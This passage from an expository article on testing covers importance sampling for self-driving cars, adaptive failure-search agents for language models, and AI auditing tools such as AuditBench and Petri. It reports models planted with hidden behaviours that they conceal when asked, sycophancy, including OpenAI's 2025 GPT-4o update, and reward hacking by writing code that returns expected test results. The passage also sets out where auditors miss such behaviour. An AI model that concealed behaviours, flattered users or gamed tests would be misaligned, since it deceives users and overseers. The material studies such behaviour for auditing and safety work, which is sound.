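Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for near-collisions that happened with only one of them. Of 2,700 starting positions, 10 led to a near-collision only with ACAS X and 22 only with TCAS. This agrees with the large simulations, in which ACAS X was safer, but the ratio of 10 to 22 doesn't estimate how much safer. A developer could use the same method after an update to look for failures that the old version avoided.

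The search's estimates of how likely failures are can only be as accurate as its model of the pilots. In some of the near-collisions, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these cases are even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out.

### Importance sampling

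A tester can steer a simulation towards failures and still estimate the failure rate by keeping track of how much the steering changed the odds. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic, and let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is

P = Σ p(x)·c(x).

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same scenario in the steered simulation. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

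P = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·c(x).

This is the average of c(x)·p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The tester can therefore run n steered simulations, weight each crash by p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by n. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose that in ordinary traffic another car cuts in sharply in one run in 1,000, and the tester raises this rate to one in ten. Each run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If 1,000 runs include 100 cut-ins and 20 of these end in a crash, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins is 20 × 0.01/1,000, or one in 5,000 runs. The unweighted rate is one in 50.

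The savings can be enormous. With n ordinary runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by the true rate) is about 1/√(nP). If P is one in a million, an error of 10% requires 100 crashes, and so about 100 million runs. Now suppose that a steered simulation crashes one time in ten and that every crash has the same weight, 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The relative error is

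√((1 − 0.1)/(0.1·n)),

which reaches 10% at n = 900.

The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every crash scenario that could occur in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 60% of crashes come from cut-ins and 40% from debris on the road, but the steered simulation never includes debris. The estimate will settle at 0.6 in a million when the true rate is 1 in a million. More runs will make the estimate look more precise but won't correct this error.

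Including debris crashes in q hardly helps if q makes them very rare. Suppose one steered run in a million ends in such a crash, and each such crash has a weight of 0.4. A test of 900 runs will almost certainly include none and give an estimate of about 0.6 in a million. About one such test in 1,100 will include one, and its estimate will be more than 400 times too high. Almost every test therefore gives too low a figure, even though the average over many tests is correct.

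Long scenarios make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q at every step. If each of 100 steps has a ratio of 1.1, the weight is almost 14,000, and if each has a ratio of 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, kept the weights under control by changing as little of the traffic as possible. Their simulator works in steps of a tenth of a second:

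1. A model built from recordings of human drivers gives each surrounding car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side.
2. A formula that estimates the risk of a crash within about a second picks out the most dangerous car and its most dangerous manoeuvre.
3. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre. The car's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their usual proportions, and all the other cars drive normally.
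4. If the car under test crashes, the program multiplies the ratios p/q from all the steps to get the weight.

This network is difficult to train by ordinary reinforcement learning because crashes are so rare that most of the data contains nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the steps in which no manoeuvre would have affected the risk of a crash. In a preliminary experiment where the network was trained only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

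For the main task, the network's reward was based on the variance of the estimate, with a penalty for each crash that grew with the crash's weight. A network that learns only from its own simulations can avoid the penalty for a kind of crash by never producing it, so q misses that kind of failure. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, its simulations had more and more crashes, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

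The table shows how many runs they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
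| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the short highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs with trained traffic and in 0.000016% with ordinary traffic. The test took 91,000 runs. About 9,000 would have given the same precision if every crash had had the same weight, so uneven weights made the test about ten times as long. It was still far shorter than ordinary simulation.

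After weighting, the crash rates from the two simulations agreed to within the precision of the experiment. The 234 million ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±27% at 90% confidence, and the comparisons for separate types of crash rest on even fewer. The comparisons could therefore have revealed a large error in the method but not a small one. The method also gave an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster for a second driving system, tested in the same traffic without retraining the network.

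The much larger speed-ups on the test tracks come from an easier problem. A real Lincoln car drove on an empty track and reacted to simulated cars around it. With the full traffic model, this would still have taken about 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues used a simpler model. The crash rates are therefore for that simplified traffic. The simulator also sent the Lincoln the positions of the simulated cars by radio, so the experiment did not test whether it could detect other cars with its own sensors.

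### Simulated traffic and real roads

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between q and p, but not for any difference between p and the real world. Feng and colleagues refer to a standard six-layer description of driving scenarios and say their study mainly covers two layers, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. Temporary changes to the road, such as construction closures, are in another layer. If a simulator contains no closures, p and q are both zero for them, and steering the simulation or weighting its results cannot show how a car handles one.

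Driving on real roads exposes a system to whatever happens there. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it is still too short a distance to compare death rates reliably, because human driving at the national average rate would have led to only about three deaths.

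The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. There were 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three instead of 58. Because that count is so small, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

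The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, also found a large reduction, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo crashed more often than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The data ended in 2024, so they are weak evidence about later software.

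On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because it considered them "an imminent hazard to public safety" there. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, its second such halt in California that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, 2026, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

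The ban is consistent with the crash record. Waymo's comparisons use human crash rates on surface streets, according to an earlier version of its safety page, so they are weak evidence about freeways. The crash record also excludes cases where a car enters a closed lane and hits nothing, although it could have killed a worker.

Now that the problem is known, testers can add construction closures to a simulator. They could then run an adaptive search for failures without knowing exactly how often closures occur. Estimating the failure rate would be harder, because p would have to include realistic frequencies for different layouts of cones and signs, and for the behaviour of workers and police.

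### Choosing which examples to label

Importance sampling can also reduce the number of labels a tester needs. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) select the examples most useful for estimating a model's error, then use weights to correct for the selection.

Suppose that the tester has N unlabelled examples and can afford M labels. If the example chosen at step m had a probability q of being chosen, its weight is

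v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1].

The term 1/((N − m + 1)·q) is p/q again, since a random choice would give each of the N − m + 1 remaining examples an equal chance. The rest of the formula adjusts for never labelling the same example twice. If 100 of 1,000 examples are labelled, the first one chosen gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under a random choice, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. The estimated error is found by multiplying each labelled example's loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by its weight and averaging the results.

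The ideal method would choose examples in proportion to their loss. Every weighted loss would then be the same, and a single label would give the exact average loss. But the tester would have to know all the losses beforehand, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, called a surrogate. To measure accuracy, they choose examples in proportion to the surrogate's estimate of how likely the tested model is to be wrong.

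The surrogate works best if it makes different mistakes from the tested model. When Kossen and colleagues used a standard image classifier trained on only 250 images as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than with random selection, probably because the classifier was confident about some of its mistakes. A random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees, gave the best results on that task. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability for every example, so that a mistake by the surrogate could not produce an enormous weight.

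In larger experiments, the surrogate was a group of networks similar to the one being tested. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to reach the same precision on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-100 it needed about half as many as random selection. These savings are far smaller than those in the driving simulations, partly because image classifiers make mistakes much more often than cars crash. As with any test set, the result applies only to the kinds of example in the pool.

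*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to language models. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions from a powerful model. These can provide a rough estimate for the whole pool, and the labelled examples correct its errors. In experiments on classifying images and predicting numbers from tables, this gave more accurate estimates than existing methods, and reliable confidence intervals with substantially fewer labels.

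## Agents that search language models for failures

Active testing picks from existing examples. A tester can also have a language model write new inputs, run them on the system being tested, and use the results to decide what to write next. This resembles steering simulated traffic towards crashes, except that nobody has a good model of how often people send each kind of prompt.

### AdaTest

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, presented an early tool of this kind, AdaTest. A language model proposes the tests and a person steers:

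1. The tester starts with a few tests on one topic, such as negative sentences that a sentiment model should not rate as positive.
2. The program shows about seven of them to a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) and asks for more. It tends to put the tests closest to failing last, where they influence the output most.
3. It runs the suggestions, typically 25 to 150 of them, through the model under test and sorts them by how badly they fail.
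4. The tester reads the top few, discards the invalid ones and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic. The next prompt draws on these.

One user worked towards a failure in this way. The sentiment model gave "This is not good" a 0% probability of being positive. It gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" 28%, a similar sentence about Thai escargot 60%, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 94%.

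Ten people experienced with language systems found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, the template-based tool. On some of the topics tested, the published CheckList tests had shown failure rates of 4% and 0% for the same Microsoft service, because the templates did not generate the sentences that failed. Twenty-four people without technical training found ten times as many failures with AdaTest as with a simpler tool, but they always used AdaTest second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold gain.

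They also fine-tuned models on the failing tests and then searched again, because repairs often caused new errors. One sentiment model learned that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, and then rated "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral too. They stopped when failures became hard to find, usually after three or four rounds.

A model debugged with AdaTest can still have failures. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes how a later tool, CoDev, searched a model that AdaTest had already debugged on six concepts. CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of error for each concept.

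### How ProbeLLM divides its effort

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search program in place of a person. It starts from benchmark questions that the model under test got wrong. A second language model then writes 100 new questions per benchmark, one at a time. Before each question, the program chooses between a broad search, which looks for a new topic, and a local search, which varies a question already asked.

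The program gives each option a score and takes the higher one:

score = E/N + β√(ln T / N),

where N is the number of questions the option has produced so far, E is how many of those the model got wrong, and T is the total for both options. The first term favours whatever has worked. The second grows when the program has neglected an option, and β sets how much that counts.

Suppose β is 1 and the program has asked 50 questions. The local search produced 40, and 24 of them exposed an error. The broad search produced 10, and three of them exposed an error. The local search scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91, and the broad search scores 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93. The program therefore tries a new topic, although the broad search has exposed errors only half as often. If the model answers the new question correctly, the broad score falls to 0.87 and the program goes back to the local search. If the model gets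 it wrong, the score rises to 0.96 and the program tries another new topic. The program then uses the same rule to choose which earlier question to build on.

For a broad search, the program sorts the existing questions into groups by meaning, takes a typical one from each, and prompts the generator to write about something else. For a local search, the generator changes names or other details but keeps the topic the same.

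### Checking the answers

Some of the errors that an automatic search finds will be in its own questions rather than in the tested model's answers. ProbeLLM therefore uses only questions with a definite answer, and the generator can search the web and run Python code to establish that answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's answer with this reference answer.

Human reviewers agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts in the sample. They found 96.4% of the questions unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. These rates are good for automatically written questions, but wrong reference answers, like faulty metamorphic relations, matter more as models improve. If every wrong reference answer led to a false report of failure, these reports would make up less than a tenth of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with an 80% error rate under this search. For GPT-5.2, with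 an error rate of 29%, they could make up more than a fifth.

### From failures to failure modes

Huang and colleagues then sort the failures into failure modes, which correspond roughly to faults. A language model first describes each error in words, and the program converts the question and this description together into a list of numbers. Failures that are alike in both respects end up close together, and a clustering algorithm finds the dense groups. The description is needed because grouping questions by subject alone would put every chemistry mistake together, whether the tested model had misremembered a fact or made an arithmetic error.

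A language model describes each group of failures using a few from the group's centre and some from its edge. Each failure from the edge is paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, to show where the weakness stops. For example, if a model miscounts the days between two dates whenever 29 February falls between them, the failures alone might suggest that it is bad with dates in general. Comparing them with a similar question about March and April that the model got right makes it easier to see that the problem is 29 February.

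Many failures don't fit any group. Depending on the model, the algorithm left out between 32% and 51% of them.

Huang and colleagues compared the groups with those they got from the models' failures on the original benchmarks:

| Model tested | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
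| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, both sources gave about 240 grouped failures, so the extra groups don't come from a larger number of failures. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and grouped them again, few groups contained failures from both. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds many weaknesses that the benchmarks miss.

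This is probably right, but the number of groups overstates it. A local search produces close variants of one question, which almost inevitably form a tight group. Also, a language model wrote all the new questions, so they may sit apart from the benchmark questions partly because of their style.

Comparing generations of models is more informative, because the method stays the same. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the error rate fell from 75% to 29% and the number of groups fell from 16 to five. The weaknesses also became more obscure. One of GPT-5.2's groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a type of spectroscopy.

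### Questions about meetings

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, used adaptive search to test assistants that answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. Their system has several roles, all filled by GPT-5.2. A planner chooses what kind of reasoning to test, such as working out who said something or listing every action item. It receives the results so far but never the transcript. A generator reads the transcript and writes questions that a participant might ask. An evaluator is given only the transcript, the question and the answer, so the planner's aim cannot bias it against an answer.

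The evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure. Khairy and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 200 questions for each of five transcripts, with three trials of each:

| How the system chose its questions | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Full adaptive search, in 20 batches of ten | 7.1% |
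| Adaptive search, one question at a time | 6.5% |
| Adaptive search without a score for neglected options | 6.2% |
| All 200 questions written at once | 4.5% |
| Kinds of reasoning picked at random | 2.9% |

In the first batch, the full search and the random version found about the same number of failures. By the fifteenth, the full search had found 3.5 times as many, so its advantage came from learning during the search and not from better opening questions. The score for neglected options, which uses much the same formula as ProbeLLM's, made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because a planner that reads its own results doesn't need much help from a formula. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that the balance between broad and local search did not predict ProbeLLM's error rate.

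The evaluator is the weak point. In a separate check, 85% of the answers it failed were actually bad, and it caught 81% of the bad ones. But that check included many deliberately flawed answers, while nearly all the answers in the search were good. If 5% of answers are bad, and the evaluator catches 81% of those and wrongly fails 2% of the good ones, it will report a failure rate of about 6%, and almost a third of the reported failures will be false.

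Across 20 transcripts and three assistants, the search found 1,047 failures. The most common were paraphrases that overstated what someone had said (27%), unsupported claims about quantity (17%) and statements attributed to the wrong speaker (16%). Khairy and colleagues then put all 1,047 questions to five models, and all five failed on 124 of them. The two weaker OpenAI models failed on only about half of the questions that the strongest one had failed on. Failures found in one model are therefore a useful starting point for testing another, but they don't replace a new search.

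### Why these are not failure rates in use

In the meetings comparison, the same assistant had a failure rate of 2.9%, 4.5% or 7.1%, depending on how the system chose the questions. These figures don't measure how often the assistant fails its users, because none of the questions came from users.

ProbeLLM's results depend just as much on the model that generates the questions. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 31% and GPT-5.2 had 32%. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, the error rates were 56% and 46%. A developer choosing between the two models would find them nearly tied on Claude's questions but GPT-5.2 clearly ahead on Llama's. Llama is the weaker generator, so some of the extra failures may come from faulty questions.

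A search can rank two models in the wrong order even if none of its questions are faulty. Suppose that 5% of users' questions are about a rare topic. Model X fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 40% of questions about that topic, while model Y fails on 5% of both. In use, X fails 2.95% of the time and Y fails 5% of the time. A search that finds X's weakness and spends 80% of its questions there will report a failure rate of 32.2% for X. It will report 5% for Y however it divides its questions, so Y will appear to fail about one-sixth as often as X.

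In the driving simulations, importance sampling corrected for this kind of steering by weighting each crash by p/q. Here, the tester has no usable value for p, the probability that a user sends a particular prompt, or for q, the probability that the search writes that prompt given all earlier results. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) present another adaptive search in *CART* and warn that its failure rates do not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

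The search can establish that a failure exists. One answer marked wrong is enough, provided the question is fair and the reference answer is right.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A tester who has found 40 kinds of failure can estimate well how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. It is very hard to estimate how many kinds remain, because a thousand could each be too rare to have turned up.

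Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking the German Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) brought it into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. If n random tests have shown f₁ types of failure exactly once each, the estimate is

probability of a new type ≈ f₁/n.

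If 12 failure types each appear exactly once in 1,000 random tests, the chance that the next test shows a new type is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Failure types that appeared more than once and tests that passed count only toward the 1,000.

One can estimate the chance that the next test will show a new type by counting the tests whose type appeared only once. Random tests could have come in any order, so each of the 1,000 was equally likely to come last. The last test would have shown a new type only if none of the other 999 shared its type, which is true of exactly 12 tests. So the last test had a 1.2% chance of showing a new type, and the next one has nearly the same chance.

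The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. Its random error is a bigger concern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this error bound is 16 percentage points, which is useless for an estimate of 1.2%. Reducing it to one point would take about 260,000 tests. But the bound has to cover the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. A count of 12 rare events typically varies by about √12, or 3.5, so an error of 0.3 or 0.4 points in 1,000 tests would be ordinary.

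The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Suppose a reviewer decides that nine of the 12 one-off failures are three weaknesses, each seen three times. Only three one-off types remain, and the estimate falls from 1.2% to 0.3% without any new tests. This would be a serious problem with ProbeLLM's groups, since a third to a half of the failures belong to no group.

Programmers use the same idea when their tests have found no errors, by counting a more common kind of event, such as reaching a new piece of code. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that the next test is at most as likely to reveal a bug as to reach new code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate in this way as an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, which can fail on a topic it has handled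 correctly a hundred times. The limit holds only if the tester's categories are fine enough that a first failure would have to fall into a new one.

### How adaptive search breaks the estimate

The argument about the order of the tests works only if the order doesn't matter, so it fails for an adaptive search, in which each test depends on the earlier ones.

Suppose a local search writes five variants of each of the 12 one-off failures from the 1,000 random tests, and all 60 variants fail in the same way as their originals. Each of the 12 types has then appeared six times. With no one-off types left, the estimated chance that a random test shows a new type of failure drops from 1.2% to zero. The true chance is unchanged, because the search found no new types.

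A broad search can instead produce a higher estimate than random tests would, because it looks for topics unlike the earlier ones and so tends to collect failures that appear only once.

When a search adapts to what it has found, its early results are a poor guide to what it will find later. Programmers met this problem first, in fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make variants of it, so their chance of finding a particular bug goes up as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

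As a simple precaution, the tester can draw a random sample and apply the Good–Turing estimate only to that sample, then search adaptively until the budget runs out.

### Do the agents find what is there?

None of these methods shows how much an adaptive search has missed. To measure that, testers need to know in advance which faults exist. They can do this by planting the faults themselves, as in mutation testing.

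*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked directly. The behaviours include flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they learned it and how firmly they avoid disclosing it.

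The searcher is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chats with the model under test until it has written about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with an extra tool. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

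With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write many varied text fragments, lets the model under test continue them, and gives the agent all the results. Two other tools that use a helper model reached 51.6% and 53.2%. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, at about 35%. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave mixed results and never matched the best tools overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

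Success rates varied widely between the models in these averages. The agent with chat alone found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only one of 16 runs on a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. Sixteen runs would find almost any behaviour if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success, but repeating a search helps little if the agent keeps looking in the same places.

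How the models had learned their behaviour mattered even more. Some had trained on documents that described it and others on example conversations that displayed it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The best tool reached 87% on the easiest group, but no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest. The 58.0% average therefore depends on the mix of models tested.

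### Evidence that the agent does not use

Petri is a widely used automated auditor. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and any tools, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation for worrying behaviour. Bloom, a related program, uses a model to write scenarios that test for one chosen behaviour, then measures how often the behaviour occurs in those scenarios.

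Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri, with its 106 standard instructions, on each of the 56 models and let their agent read summaries of the 50 most striking conversations. This extra evidence lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%.

With Petri's evidence, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it, but success on the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern dramatic situations such as sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours are of that kind.

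Agents sometimes misread strong evidence or failed to pursue it. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agents followed up with general questions about coding.

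In other cases the agent did not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own text for the model to continue, it never did. This explains much of the benefit of a helper model, which writes the text whether or not the agent would have thought to.

A developer of auditing tools could easily miss all this, because a tool seems to work if people can see the hidden behaviour in its output. To learn whether an agent will find more with the tool, the developer has to test it in complete runs. A more capable agent might well use the same evidence better.

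### What the auditor has read

An auditor's results also depend on the background material it is given, as well as on the model under test. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) varied this material while running Petri on coding agents. In one condition, the auditor could browse the code of a real software project, which other researchers had found makes test scenarios more realistic. In another, it could read transcripts of the target model taking a related benchmark.

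The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. The table gives the average score from a panel of three judge models, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each average is based on about 20 audits.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Real code | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
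| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 appears to fail almost never in one test condition and almost always in another. The two conditions differ only in the auditor and the material it was given to read.

When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, most of the increase seen with the transcripts remained. The abstract describes how to set up a task that invites cheating, and the auditor probably needed that more than information about the target's habits. When they repeated the experiment with another team's scenarios for reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, and a library of real code lowered them for three of the four pairs. For sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, neither the transcripts nor the code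 had a consistent effect.

The low scores with real code are hard to interpret because they fit two explanations. The code may have limited the auditor to an ordinary project in which the target had little reason to cheat. Or a realistic setting may make the target behave better, in which case the lower score is more accurate. Models that notice they are being tested make the scores even harder to interpret. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before relying on any of them. A report of a Petri score should at least name the auditor and describe everything it could read.

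### Planted behaviours and natural ones

AuditBench measures how well agents find behaviours deliberately planted in language models. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

There is some reason to think that real faults are harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually over months of varied training may be more diffuse. The training method also matters, since changing it was enough to lower the benchmark's average success rate from 51.3% to 22.2%. Nobody knows which of the benchmark's four groups is most like a real model with a real fault.

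On the other hand, several of the planted behaviours are so odd that few auditors would think to look for them. One model, for example, becomes increasingly protective of the dignity of inanimate objects. Natural faults may be more predictable, and a model that has never learned to hide a fault may reveal it more readily. The agent was a small model, and all the main results come from tests on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so neither the agent nor the models it tested represent the strongest systems of late 2026.

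Two features of the scoring probably inflate the agents' results. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which is a mild form of reusing a test set. The list of 14 behaviours is also now public, so an agent that had memorised ten of them could score 71% without asking any questions.

A larger gap is that every model in the benchmark has something to find, and the agent has this information. It always makes ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without lowering its score. The success rate therefore doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model. Wrong guesses are also hard to count, because the underlying Llama model has quirks of its own, and the agent gets no credit for correctly reporting them.

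Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour before an audit and, generously, that the auditor never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 6.7% if the auditor catches 35.5% of such behaviours, and to 4.5% if it catches 58.0%.

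## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

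OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that the update passed. Scores on fixed sets of prompts looked good. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests tracked it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

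The A/B test used real conversations, so unrealistic prompts can't explain why it missed the problem. The weak point was the oracle, because OpenAI judged the new version by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people often like a model that agrees with them. The update had also added the thumbs ratings to the training rewards, which OpenAI believes contributed to the sycophancy, so the A/B test scored the model partly on the same signal that had probably made it worse.

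### Deployment Simulation in five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI now uses before releases. It predicts how often a new model, X, will misbehave by replaying conversations that people had with the current model, Y:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it.
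2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often it occurs. If 12 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After the release, run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

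The last step is unusual because most safety tests produce a score but no forecast, so their results can't be checked against what happens after the release.

The method simulates only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have responded to it. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 for harmful content, such as harassment, and 9 for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The categories include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy in general, so catching the 2025 update's sycophancy in a simulation would have depended partly on the audit.

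The researchers made forecasts for the last three releases, but those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4 they registered predictions before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April 2026, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The data exclude business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models.

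### Whether the forecasts were any good

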